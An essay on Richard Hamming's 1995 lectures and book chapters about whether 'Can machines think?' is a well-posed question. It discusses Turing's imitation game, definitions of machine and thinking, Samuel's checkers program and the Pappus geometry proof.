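# Richard Hamming on whether "Can machines think?" is a well-posed question

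## Hamming's lectures and the question he inherited

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician whose error-correcting codes let computers find and correct errors in stored data. In April 1995 he gave three lectures on artificial intelligence (AI) to military graduate students in California. He covered the same material in chapters 6 to 8 of his book *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (1997). The lectures and chapters center on the question "Can machines think?" Hamming called the question mis-stated and complained that nobody had defined its terms, but he held that anyone planning a technical career still has to reach a view on it.

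A well-posed question is one whose terms are clear enough that some possible evidence would settle it. "Can a program beat the world chess champion?" is well-posed because the rules define a win and a match can settle it. Hamming explained the prominence of games in AI research in much the same way, saying that nobody can dispute the rules or who won. "Can machines think?" has no such rules. Hamming called the question "mis-stated", and did not use the phrase "well-posed" in these chapters. He reserved "the wrong question" for a related puzzle he had set himself, about the smallest program that could think.

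### The career and the course

Hamming had meant to become an engineer. Loomis and Potter (2002) recount in *Richard W. Hamming*, a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, that his only scholarship offer came from the University of Chicago, which gave no engineering degree at the time, so he studied mathematics. He finished a doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1942. In April 1945 he joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, where his job was to keep the IBM relay computers running so that the physicists could go back to theory. A year later he moved to Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, and stayed for thirty years.

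The codes date from that period. A binary digit is either 0 or 1, so a wrong digit can be corrected by flipping it once it has been located. Loomis and Potter explain that six check digits are enough to do this for a string of fifty digits, which leaves forty-four for the message. Six binary digits form 64 patterns, enough to assign one to each of the fifty positions and one to "no error". In 1968 Hamming received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for this work and for his numerical methods and automatic coding systems, according to the citation in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Hamming Resources*. He spent much of his working life on other people's problems, and Victor (2018), in the *Foreword* to a later edition of the book, describes him as a kind of internal mathematical consultant. He had also built up and run a computing centre, and he came to machine thinking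 after decades of finding out which jobs computers were good for.

In 1976 he left for the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey with the aim, in his words, of "teaching future admirals how to think". The resulting course was nicknamed "Hamming on Hamming". Nearly all the students were selected officers from the American armed services, with about 15 per cent from foreign forces. Hamming told them that the course had no real technical content. Its subject was "style of thinking", and it used digital filters and coding theory as illustrations. He defined education as knowing what to do and when and why to do it, and training as knowing how. By his reckoning, technical knowledge had doubled about every 17 years since Newton, and half of what the students had just learned would be obsolete in 15 years. He therefore picked 2020 as a convenient date to prepare them for.

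An example of Hamming's style in the first chapter bears directly on what makes a question well-posed. He took two common claims, that knowledge doubles every 17 years and that 90 per cent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now, and asked whether they were compatible. Suppose the number of scientists grows exponentially and each adds knowledge at a constant rate. Then both quantities double every 17 years, and if a scientist's lifetime is L years, the share of all scientists still living is 1 − 2^(−L/17). With L = 55 this is about 0.89, so the claims are compatible. In the course's opening lecture on 28 March 1995, ten days before he turned to thinking machines, Hamming (1995), in *Learning to Learn*, pointed out that to do the calculation he had to decide what he meant by the lifetime of a scientist, which he had not thought about before. He recommended the same exercise for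 any striking figure in the press, and reported that very often the claims were too vague to model.

### Three lectures and three chapters

The course list in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Hamming on Hamming* dates the AI lectures to 7, 11 and 13 April 1995. They correspond to chapters 6, 7 and 8, in that order. Chapter 6 raises the question and the trouble with its terms, and chapter 7 covers what programs had achieved by the early 1990s. Chapter 8 is only a couple of pages long and leaves the question to the reader as an exercise.

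In the table of contents, all three chapters are titled "Limits of Computer Applications", followed by "AI". Hamming had just covered the history of computer hardware, software and applications. He had ended the first two histories with remarks on how far their subjects could go, and he wanted to do the same for applications. He therefore took up AI as a question about which kinds of things computers can and perhaps cannot do, not how fast they are or how much they can store. He thought "AI" was a dubious name with no single meaning, and substituted "Can machines think?" as a narrower question with a sharper focus. At the end of chapter 7 he admitted that he could not do for applications what he had done for hardware and software, and that their limits "remain an open question".

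The first lecture, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – I* (1995), opens differently, judging by the school's published summary rather than a transcript of the recording. Hamming told the class that he had spent much of the previous night and that day thinking about the topic and asking friends what they really believed, and that his material would differ somewhat from the book. He then named the listener's "personal ego" as the underlying problem, because people know that machines calculate faster, more cheaply and more reliably than they do, without getting bored, and they do not like to feel inferior to something they have built.

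Chapter 6 has no such opening. It begins with the limits of computers and the early history of AI. The remark that people want to preserve their feeling of self-importance appears only near the end of chapter 7, and chapter 8 has a similar one. The lecture seems to have changed the order and weight of the points more than their content. The change still matters because an injured ego gives people a motive to define thinking in their own favour, and in the lecture Hamming put that motive before the definitions. It is harder to say how the rest of the lecture went, because after the passage on ego the summary repeats the opening of chapter 6 almost word for word. The summaries of *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – II* (1995) and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – III* (1995) likewise match the openings of chapters 7 and 8.

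### Turing's substitute for the question

The question had been famous for forty-five years by then. The British mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with it, but immediately declined to take it in that form. Defining "machine" and "think" would be the natural first step, but Turing argued that if the definitions follow ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by a survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. A poll could show what people are willing to call thinking, but not whether machines can think.

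Turing offered a game instead of a definition. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, the machine's rival is a man. In the simpler version that came to be called the "Turing test", a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person using typed messages alone.

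Typing the conversation separates intellectual from physical abilities, so a machine isn't at a disadvantage for lacking a face or a voice. The questions can be about almost anything. Turing's samples include a chess problem, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a request for a sonnet, which the witness declines. The witness takes about thirty seconds to do the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, as a person, or a machine imitating one, might.

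Turing also had to define "machine." He wanted to include machines built by any engineering technique, even those whose builders could not explain how they worked, and to exclude human beings born in the usual way. These wishes conflict, because engineers might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and nobody would call that building a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. He argued that this is less restrictive than it seems, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves in distinct steps from one definite state to another. The question then becomes whether someone could program one such computer, suitably enlarged, to play the game well.

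Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of around 10^9 binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He believed the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he did not think he could drop it altogether, since people would disagree about whether his substitute was fair.

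Turing's prediction is certainly well-posed, because it names a date, a length of conversation and a success rate that anyone can check. His general question is only half well-posed. He was asking whether *imaginable* computers would do well at the game, not whether existing ones would, so a success would settle the question, but a failure would show only that nobody had yet written the right program. The game also differs from the question it replaced. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, and that such a machine could fail the game. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well.

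Hamming's account of Turing's test is slightly inaccurate. He describes two teletype lines, one leading to a human and one to a programmed machine, and credits Turing with the claim that if the average person cannot tell them apart, this is proof of thinking. Turing more cautiously offered the test as a replacement for the question. Hamming was more accurate when he said that Turing had in a sense evaded the question. He disliked the test for starting with the hard case, but he agreed with Turing that the question's original wording was inadequate.

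### Why an engineer needs a view

Turing could set aside the question "Can machines think?" and work on a new one. Hamming thought his students could not, because they would soon be deciding where their organisations used computers. In his view, an officer who believes that machines cannot think will be slow to use them, while one who is sure that they can is likely to fall into "a first class failure". He concluded that each person has to come to terms with a different question, "To what extent can machines think?"

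Hamming had seen people both underestimate and overestimate computers. His boss at Bell Laboratories, the network theorist Hendrik Bode, had made his reputation with the mathematics of complex variables. Hamming told the class in the opening lecture that Bode regarded computing machines as the wrong way to do the work. Hamming himself kept underestimating how much computing he would need. Once he deliberately guessed very high, and a couple of years later he found that even that guess was too low. Meanwhile, almost all the experts' predictions about AI from the previous ten, twenty and thirty years had failed because they expected too much. This is one man's experience, but it supports the claim that both errors were common and neither was safe.

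Hamming's main example in chapter 6 is a vehicle exploring the surface of Mars. A signal to Earth and back may take 20 minutes or more. Suppose the vehicle passes between two rocks, turns a little, and the ground begins to fall away under its front wheels. Simply backing up will not save it, and there is no time to ask Earth for advice, so its designers must have built some degree of "intelligence" into it. He thought such cases were becoming more typical. The fastest aircraft of the day were unstable by design, and computers corrected them millisecond by millisecond, which no pilot could do, while the pilot supplied the broad strategy. If that computer fails, he told the students, the pilot is finished. He thought a human on standby would not help much, since people get bored and respond badly when the rare event comes. When people said they would never let their life depend on a machine,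 he pointed out that people with pacemakers already do.

The pacemaker shows only that people depend on machines, and few people would call steadying an aircraft thought. Only the Mars vehicle has to do something like judging an unfamiliar situation, and even then an engineer could specify, build and test it without any opinion on whether it thinks. The argument establishes that technical people need a view about which tasks they can hand over to machines, and that they cannot wait for an agreed definition of thinking before they form it. Hamming came close to saying this himself, since he preferred to ask which of life's burdens machines can ease rather than which human abilities they can match.

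Hamming kept the word "think" partly because he believed that people's opinions about whether machines can think distort their practical judgement. He reported that class discussions of the question were hostile to machines year after year, though a little less so each time, and that students clung to their supposed superiority when they could have been looking for places where a machine would improve matters. This was his impression as a teacher, and he gave no figures for it. But it explains why chapter 8 asks the reader to hold two discussions, one on whether machines can think and one on future uses of computers in the reader's own field. Hamming did not mind which side anyone took, provided they had good reasons and could state them clearly. The surer they were of one side, the more he wanted them to argue the other, and he asked them to say what evidence they would accept that they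 were wrong.

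## What is undefined in the question

Hamming wrote in chapter 6 that without definitions of "thinking" and "machine" there can be no real proof that machines can or cannot think. It is also hard to say what evidence would change your mind when the words in the question have no settled meaning. Hamming wanted definitions that a programmer could turn into a program. He complained that nobody could define "information" that way, and he found "computer", "learning", "ideas" and "decisions" just as fuzzy when he tested them against the same standard.

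In chapter 8, Hamming suggested in an aside that "clearly specified" perhaps means that you can write a program. This standard is ambiguous, because the program might recognise thinking or might do it. These are different achievements, just as checking a finished proof is far easier for a computer than finding one. If he meant a program that thinks, anyone who defined thinking clearly enough would already have built a thinking machine, which would settle the question. Requiring only a program that recognises thinking is more reasonable, and is close to requiring that the question be well-posed.

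### Programs and machines

Hamming first corrected the question to be about programs, restating it as whether we can write programs that will produce "thinking" from a "von Neumann type machine". Such a computer, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, stores its instructions with its data and carries them out one at a time. In chapter 3, Hamming had explained that a register holds the address of the next instruction. The machine fetches that instruction, carries it out, adds one to the address and starts again, unless the instruction was to jump to another address. It follows this cycle whether it is working out a payroll or playing chess, and Hamming stressed that people, not the machine, attach meaning to the bits.

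If some computers think and others do not, the program must make most of the difference. Hamming knew how much a program can change a computer, because in about 1956 he wrote one that made the IBM 650 look to its users like a machine with a different form of instruction and a different kind of arithmetic. Turing also thought that getting a machine to play the imitation game was mainly a programming problem. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to about 10^9 digits, which is also the storage he thought the game would need.

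The restatement makes failure harder to interpret. Nobody can try every program, so a long run of failures is only weak evidence that no program would work. Hamming begins his list of observations in chapter 8 by noting that computers may not think yet because "programmers are stupid", and then warns that belief in thinking machines may be wishful.

Hamming restricted the restatement to von Neumann machines because of neural nets, which learn from examples of inputs and acceptable outputs. Some people argued that a neural net built as a physical device, rather than simulated on a digital computer, might do what no digital computer can, though Hamming added that it might not. Turing had considered a similar worry about the nervous system, which does not work in distinct steps. He compared it with the differential analyser, a calculating machine that handles continuous quantities. A digital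 computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but it could give answers of the right sort. If asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. This resolves the worry only if the answers are all that matters. Someone who thinks the physical process matters too can keep Hamming's restriction to von Neumann machines.

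The word "write" is also unclear when applied to neural nets, because someone writes the learning procedure but not the steps the net ends up following. Hamming had said in chapter 4 that once neural nets are built they "are really not programmed at all", and he expected them to play a large part in the future of computing. His restatement therefore fits the programs he described in detail better than it fits neural nets.

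### What counts as a machine

In the late 1940s Hamming and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories argued about what a machine is. One colleague said that a machine could not have organic parts, but withdrew the definition when Hamming replied that it would rule out wooden parts. "To be nasty", Hamming then supposed that engineers might learn to remove a large part of a frog's nervous system, keep it alive and use it for storage. He asked whether that would be a machine, and how people would feel if it worked as content-addressable storage, which finds an item by its content rather than its location.

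The wood example refutes the definition it was aimed at. The frog example is more awkward, because either answer causes a problem. If the device is a machine, then machines can contain living nerve tissue, and it is hard to say why a whole brain should not count. If it is not, then a computer can stop being a machine when someone replaces its storage with another kind that does the same job. Turing's restriction to digital computers avoids most of this, since it depends on how a device works, not what it is made of. He pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a digital computer designed in the nineteenth century, was to run entirely on wheels and cards, so electricity cannot be essential.

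Ordinary speakers do seem to care about such things. In a small online survey reported in *Empirical Investigations*, Livengood and Sytsma asked separate groups whether a machine, a computer or a robot could think. The share answering yes was 26 per cent for a machine (17 of 65 people), 36 per cent for a computer (27 of 75) and 48 per cent for a robot (27 of 56). Only the difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant. Yet 138 of the 140 people in the first two groups said that computers are machines, and everyone in the third said that robots are. If robots are machines and a robot could think, then a machine could think, so the share answering yes should not rise as the noun gets narrower. Livengood and Sytsma also report earlier work by Sytsma on pain. People were generally unwilling to say that a simple robot with hard metal parts felt pain, but became mildly willing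 when its "hands" were soft and fleshy. Hamming's colleague may have had a bad definition, but other people share the intuition behind it.

### What counts as thinking

Hamming observed that most people want a definition of thinking that includes them and excludes stones and trees. They disagree about the higher animals. Some reserve the word for the kind of work Newton and Einstein did, but people usually dislike this definition because it would exclude most of us. The Jesuit-trained engineer at Bell Laboratories defined thinking as what humans can do and machines cannot, which does include the rest of us. In each case, people judge the definition by whether it fits what they already believed about the examples. This works well enough for stones and for Einstein, but it doesn't help with machines, because people don't already agree about whether machines think.

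The Turing test was the popular way to avoid the difficulty. Hamming objected that it "flies in the face" of ordinary scientific method, which tackles easier problems before harder ones. Holding a conversation on any subject is a very hard problem. The test is also little use for comparing early programs, since a poor one and a much better one would both fail.

Hamming had some excuse for reading the test as a proof of thinking, because Turing's paper in one place calls the game "our criterion for 'thinking'". But the "average" interrogator appears only in Turing's forecast, not in the rules of the game.

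Hamming was right that the imitation game is a poor guide to early progress, but Turing did not use it as one. He suggested starting with a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He had already taught a few things to a simple "child machine", but he thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He was unsure whether to begin with an abstract activity such as chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English, and he recommended trying both.

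### The smallest program that could think

To find an easier case, Hamming asked himself what the smallest program, or close to the smallest, was that he would believe could think. He considered this every night in bed for a year, got nowhere, and decided that it was "the wrong question".

Suppose that, for a given machine and programming language, every program either thinks or does not, and at least one does. The length of a program is a whole number of symbols, and any non-empty set of positive whole numbers has a smallest member, so there is a shortest program that thinks, though there may be more than one of that length. No part of such a program thinks, because every part is shorter than the whole. This is true of each half of the program, and of what remains after a single instruction is deleted.

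The idea of a smallest thinking program is valid, but its length depends on the programming language. If a language has a built-in instruction that runs a thinking program, the smallest program is one instruction long. Hamming's system for the IBM 650 worked rather like this, with short instructions whose meaning came from subroutines stored elsewhere. Searching for the smallest thinking program makes sense only if everything the program relies on counts towards its length.

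A sharp boundary between thinking and unthinking programs is not absurd in itself, though it seems strange that one instruction could separate them. Neither half of the shortest program that prints the first hundred prime numbers does the job, nor does any shorter program. Whether a program prints those primes is still a yes-or-no matter, and this puzzles nobody because anyone can check the output. Hamming took his failure to find a smallest thinking program as a reason to suspect that thinking is "a matter of degree", but he had no way to check whether a program was thinking.

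Hamming's failure has at least two possible explanations besides thinking being a matter of degree. The word "think" may be vague, as "heap" is, since no particular number of grains turns a pile of sand into a heap. Or there may be an exact boundary that we do not know how to find. Mathematics has a close parallel, since every finite output has a shortest program that produces it, but no general procedure can find that program. A year of failed introspection does not show which explanation is right. Hamming seems to have known that he was guessing, as he wrote "perhaps" and "maybe".

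Hamming's preferred question, "To what extent can machines think?", replaces the undefined boundary between thinking and not thinking with a scale that he also left undefined. A balance shows which of two stones weighs more, but to say that one program thinks more than another, we would have to know what to measure. The question may still be the better one for an engineer, who can often see that one program does everything another does and more.

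People disagree about what counts as a clear case of thinking, and this is a bigger problem for the question "Can machines think?" than the lack of a sharp boundary. A vague boundary alone need not prevent an answer. People who cannot say where heaps begin still agree that a truckload of sand is one, and a single machine that everyone accepted as a clear case of thinking would likewise settle the question, wherever the boundary lay.

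In chapter 7 Hamming considered another way thinking might arise from parts that do not think. He said we believe there is no friction between molecules, but most large structures show it, so an effect can come from the organisation of parts that lack it. People often blamed the failures of AI on machines that were too small or too slow, and some concluded that a big enough machine would think automatically. Hamming thought the program mattered more, but he allowed that thinking might be just "an artifact of largeness", and said one cannot flatly deny this without knowing what thinking is.

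If thinking is like friction, it is no surprise that neither half of the smallest program thinks. But thinking need not come in degrees, because an effect of size can also set in suddenly. Turing used the example of an atomic pile, in which the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away if the pile is below a critical size, but otherwise grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, giving back on average less than one idea for each one they receive, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He did not offer this as a convincing argument, and the friction comparison is no stronger. Physicists know that large structures have friction because they can measure it. The comparison leaves open the possibility that size alone could produce thinking, but gives no reason to expect it.

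### Definitions from the class

Hamming's students had their own suggestions. The record of the class discussion is a set of slides that other people made in 2003. The slides condense each contribution to a few lines, so a missing reply may only mean that nobody wrote it down.

One student defined thinking as the ability to ask questions, and argued that questions come from needs, which a computer doesn't have. Another defined it as the ability to depart from one's standard program, but the same entry asks whether someone would have had to program that departure too, and whether the same might be true of humans at a deeper level. A third accepted that machines think, since thinking is mostly applying what we know to solve a problem, but held that they cannot feel. The slides include no reply from Hamming to any of the three.

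They do give his replies to similar points. When a student said that a computer cannot operate outside the paradigms its programmer gave it, Hamming asked about how children learn and whether we are any different. In response to the claim that nobody can program love and hate, he asked what would happen if a computer had the same sensory experience as a human. Another student suspected that computers only simulate thinking, and added that if a computer printed "Can a computer think?", the program would be asking the question, not the computer. Hamming answered that teachers sometimes feel a class is only simulating intelligence.

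Hamming was mostly asking whether humans would pass the test that the student had set for machines. This is a good way to expose a double standard, but it does little to clarify the definitions, some of which are clearer than others. We can observe whether a program asks questions that help it find an answer, but whether it needs the answer, or is glad to have it, is as unclear as whether it thinks.

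### Fact, usage or decision

Several people have doubted that there is anything here to find out. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a conference in Austin in November 1984, in *The threats to computing science*, that the question whether machines can think is "about as relevant" as whether submarines can swim. He said only that the question was irrelevant, in a passage about how the founders had confused the field, but the line is often taken as a remark about words, since we can describe exactly how a submarine moves and still hesitate to say that it swims. Hamming similarly observed that engineers who copy something in nature usually do it differently, as with aeroplanes, which have fixed wings while birds flap theirs. But he thought the question was relevant, because it affected what his students would do with computers.

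In his *Blue Book* lectures of the 1930s, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein considered whether a machine can think. As Livengood and Sytsma recount, he contrasted this with whether a machine can liquefy a gas, which people could once have settled by building one. He said the sentence "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if one had asked what colour the number 3 is. If he was right, the problem is in our language, and a better machine would not solve it. Livengood and Sytsma accept that usage matters but conclude that researchers should study it by experiment. They think Turing dismissed a Gallup poll too quickly, though they agree that simply asking people whether machines can think would not be enough.

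Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, argued that whether a robot could be conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". By conscious he meant having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits. He imagined a robot, Oscar, whose internal states are related to one another, to its senses and to its behaviour just as a psychological theory says ours are. He then imagined robots that build their own robots and wonder whether these have sensations. The builders know the full physical and psychological description of what they have built, and Putnam saw no reason to suppose a further property hidden from them. He thought we would be in the same position with Oscar and would have to decide whether to accept such robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. He preferred to accept them, since excluding them for having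 hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

Putnam also reported the philosopher Paul Ziff's argument that the question does have an answer, which is no. Only living things can be conscious, and we tell whether something is alive by its structure. If a flower turns out to be full of gears and vacuum tubes, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. On this view, we can settle whether Oscar is conscious by opening him up. Putnam replied with a case much like Hamming's frog. He imagined engineers building two artefacts with the same psychology, one from soft, protoplasm-like material and one from hardware. Under Ziff's rule, the soft one could be alive and conscious and the other a mere machine, but Putnam did not believe that the meaning of "alive" requires this. Plants do little, so we judge them by structure, but with something that acts like a person,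 behaviour and its organisation should count for much more.

Putnam also discussed a traditional view that Oscar either has a mind or lacks one, and that we can never know which. On this view, the question would be factual but not well-posed, because no possible evidence would settle it.

Putnam's argument that the question calls for a decision depends on Oscar being psychologically just like us, with nothing about his workings left to learn. No program Hamming described came close to this. His students could still discover much about what those programs did, including whether they improved with experience and whether they found anything their programmers had not known.

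## Learning, originality and the way a task is done

Partway through chapter 6, Hamming wrote that he could get a machine to print "I have a soul" and nobody would be impressed, though people give more credit to the same words from a human. He called this a stalemate and turned from arguing about words to what programs had done, starting with games, where nobody can dispute the result.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best known of these programs, gave fuller reasons for choosing games. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) asked for definite rules and a definite goal, but also for an activity that many people understood and enough expert knowledge to measure progress against. Samuel also wanted a game in which no known procedure could guarantee a win or a draw. Exploring every line of play in checkers would involve perhaps 10^40 choices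 of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three billion choices a second.

### Where the rules run out

Hamming's example is tic-tac-toe on a 4×4×4 cube, in which a player wins by filling four cells in a line. The cube has 64 cells and 76 winning lines: 48 parallel to the edges, 24 diagonals of flat layers, and 4 running from corner to opposite corner. The eight corner cells and the eight central cells lie on seven lines each, and the other 48 cells lie on four each. A program should therefore favour those sixteen "hot" cells in the opening. It should choose among them at random, because an opponent could slowly find the weakness in a standard opening and exploit it every time.

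After that the program applies fixed rules in order. It completes a line if it holds three of the cells, and otherwise blocks an opponent who holds three. Next it looks for a move that creates a fork, which is two threats when the opponent can block only one. If it finds none, it blocks the opponent's fork. If none of these rules applies, a player can still force the opponent's reply by placing a third piece on an open line, and a series of such moves may build a fork. But a player who starts too soon loses the initiative, and one who waits too long lets the opponent attack first. Hamming knew of no exact rule for when to begin, so the program has to rely on heuristics, rules that often lead to a good result but do not guarantee one.

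Hamming set aside ordinary flat tic-tac-toe because it has a known strategy for getting a draw, and "we believe at the moment" that playing by a known strategy isn't thinking. But the 4×4×4 game he chose instead has a known strategy too, since Oren Patashnik published a computer-aided proof in 1980 that the first player can always win. A program using Hamming's heuristics would have played exactly as before, so it would be odd to say that the proof stopped it from thinking. The relevant question seems to be whether the program itself follows such a strategy, which depends on how it plays.

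### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program scored a position by adding up features such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. In Hamming's account, Samuel copied the program, changed one or more weights in the copy, and had the two versions play, say, ten games. The version that won more games was kept. The machine kept changing the same weights until it could not improve them further, then moved on to others, cycling through the weights repeatedly.

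Samuel's own description is a little different. To choose a move, the program looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards on the assumption that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for it. For training, Samuel had it act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after every move:

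- Alpha compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score its look-ahead now produced.
- If the new score was higher, Alpha had undervalued the earlier position, so the features that had counted in its favour gained weight and those that had counted against it lost weight. If the new score was lower, the changes went the other way.
- If Alpha won the game, Beta received Alpha's weights.
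- If Alpha lost, it got a black mark. After three of these the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, to shake it out of a rut.

In Hamming's version, the program makes blind changes and learns only from who wins. Samuel's program also learned during the game, by using later, better-informed judgements to correct earlier ones. That is closer to what people usually mean by learning from experience, so Hamming's simplification made his example look weaker than it was. He was right that the program learned to play better than the person who wrote it. Samuel reported that this could happen after 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

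Hamming also wrote, wrongly, that the program beat "a Connecticut State checker champion". Its opponent was Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, who lost one game to it in 1962. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. Schaeffer also checked the game with his own much stronger program, Chinook. The game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, a blunder that gave away a king. Samuel's program later blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a self-described "checkers master", but the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* still describes him as state champion and fourth in the nation.

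The program did badly against the best players. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that in 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail and drew one hurried game in person. Schaeffer writes that it lost four games to Hellman and four to his challenger in 1966. The two accounts may describe separate occasions, and the program won no games in either. These results do not affect the claim that the program learned, which depends on whether it improved.

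Samuel's checkers program was limited in what it could learn. Samuel supplied the list of 38 features it chose from, and he found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. In 1967 he put this first among the program's defects and reported no progress on it. He also fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if he had reversed this rule, the program would have played "give-away" checkers and learned to play it better and better.

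### The isosceles triangle

In chapter 7 Hamming turned from learning to originality, using the example of a program that proved theorems in school geometry. The programmers gave it a triangle ABC in which AB equals BC, and asked it to show that the angles at A and C are equal. Most people would bisect the angle at B and prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent, meaning equal in every respect. The program drew no extra lines and compared triangle ABC with triangle CBA, the same triangle read in the opposite order. AB in the first equals CB in the second, BC equals BA, and the angle at B is common to both. Two triangles that agree in two sides and the angle between them are congruent, so the angle at A equals the angle at C.

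Hamming called the proof elegant, correct and surprising. He said the program's writers had not known it, though his copy of Euclid had it in a footnote. ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) traces the proof to Pappus of Alexandria, who worked around AD 320, and reports the mathematician Michael Deakin's findings about its modern history. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1981 interview that he had produced the proof himself "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". ThatsMaths concludes that people had wrongly credited a computer. By then the story had become a stock example of machine creativity. Deakin's *From Pappus to today* (2016) opens with a version that contrasts the inventive computer with schools that stifle inventive children.

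Minsky's recollections support only part of this correction. In 1956 he sketched a theorem-proving procedure on paper, pretended to be the machine, and reached the proof within a few hours. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM was so impressed that he recruited a young physicist, Herbert Gelernter, to write a real program. According to the published interview, that program was working by 1959 and found the same proof. So a computer probably did produce the proof, but long after Pappus and about three years after Minsky. Hamming's claim that the programmers did not know the proof is harder to believe, because Minsky's success with it had started the project. This account relies on memories from about twenty-five years later.

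The proof is less remarkable as the result of a search than it looks. There are only six ways to match the corners of a triangle with its own corners, and only two of them are sure to pair equal sides with equal sides. One leaves every corner where it is and shows only that each angle equals itself. The other swaps A and C, which gives the proof. A program that looks for congruent triangles before drawing any new lines has almost nothing else to try. Minsky thought that people miss the proof because they are reluctant to treat one triangle as two, and that his imaginary machine's originality came from its ignorance.

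### Was it "programmed in"?

Hamming himself raised the objection that the programmers had, in a sense, put the result in, because they had told the program to try the theorem as it stood and to draw extra lines only if it got stuck. He replied that a geometry course also loads a program into the student, though less efficiently, and that more students would have found the proof if they had learned to work in that order. He argued similarly that if Samuel's checkers program did not really learn, because Samuel had told it how to improve, then people do not really learn either, since they also start with a program, though "a somewhat larger" one.

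This reply works against the usual form of the objection. A program that stored Pappus's proof and printed it on request would deserve no credit. Gelernter's program had a method rather than the stored proof, as does a student who has learned to look for congruent triangles. ThatsMaths mentions a schoolchild who lost marks for giving Pappus's proof in an examination. Nobody would say that the child's teacher had found the proof. If learning a method beforehand ruled out originality, hardly anyone would ever have been original.

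There are good reasons to think that the student has much more than the program had, though they do not show that the program's proof was any less its own. Someone who has taken the course can notice that the two triangles are one, see that the proof is really about symmetry, and look for symmetry in other problems. Samuel admitted that his approach needed a new program for each new application. *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983) describes computers as "obedient servants" that would learn if people told them to and told them how, whereas children learn to talk even if no one sets out to teach them. Samuel thought researchers had so far failed to tell computers how. Hamming's "somewhat larger" was therefore a guess about something nobody had managed to write.

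### Logical and psychological novelty

Hamming distinguished logical novelty from psychological novelty. A result is logically novel if the starting rules and data do not already imply it, and psychologically novel if they do imply it but it still surprises whoever supplied them. He held that a machine in working order produces only psychological novelty, and that programmers encounter it often. Turing had similarly replied to Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything by saying that machines often took him by surprise.

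Hamming warned readers not to think psychological novelty trivial, because mathematics contains no other kind. Once mathematicians have fixed the postulates, definitions and logic, every theorem they can prove is already implied. This is true of Pappus's proof and of the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026, but not of the postulates themselves. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and could be listed by a mechanical procedure leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor refuted. A mathematician who adopts a new axiom to settle one of these statements goes beyond what the old axioms implied. Hamming's claim allows for this, since it applies only once the postulates are given.

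Hamming was less careful about people. He noted that discoverers' own reports often show how past experience led them to the result, and concluded that their discoveries, too, were only psychologically novel. But experience can lead someone to an idea without logically implying it. He could have argued from physics instead that the state of a brain and its surroundings determines what the person thinks next. In that case nothing anyone does is logically novel, and the distinction between logical and psychological novelty cannot separate people from machines.

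Logical novelty may not be worth much. A program that draws on a truly random source can print things that its rules and data do not imply, but nobody admires it for that. Hamming discussed the old claim that monkeys at typewriters would eventually produce every book in the British Museum. He pointed out that the wait would be far too long and that you might not recognise the valuable pages when they came. Random typing on 27 keys would take more than 10^57 attempts on average to produce a particular forty-character line. The hard part is finding something valuable in a reasonable time, and Gelernter's program could do that in a very small domain without any logical novelty.

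### Judging by the method

Near the end of chapter 7 Hamming suggested that thinking might lie in how something is done rather than in what is done. When he watched a child learning to multiply two three-digit numbers, he felt the child was thinking. When he did the same multiplication himself, it felt more like "conditioned responses", and when a computer did it, he did not feel that it was thinking at all. Chess gave him a similar impression. Programs examined millions of positions a second, while human players reported looking at perhaps 50 to 100 before a move. The machines often won "by volume of computations" rather than by insight, "whatever 'insight' means". He regretted that researchers had taken up games to study human thought and had ended up just trying to win.

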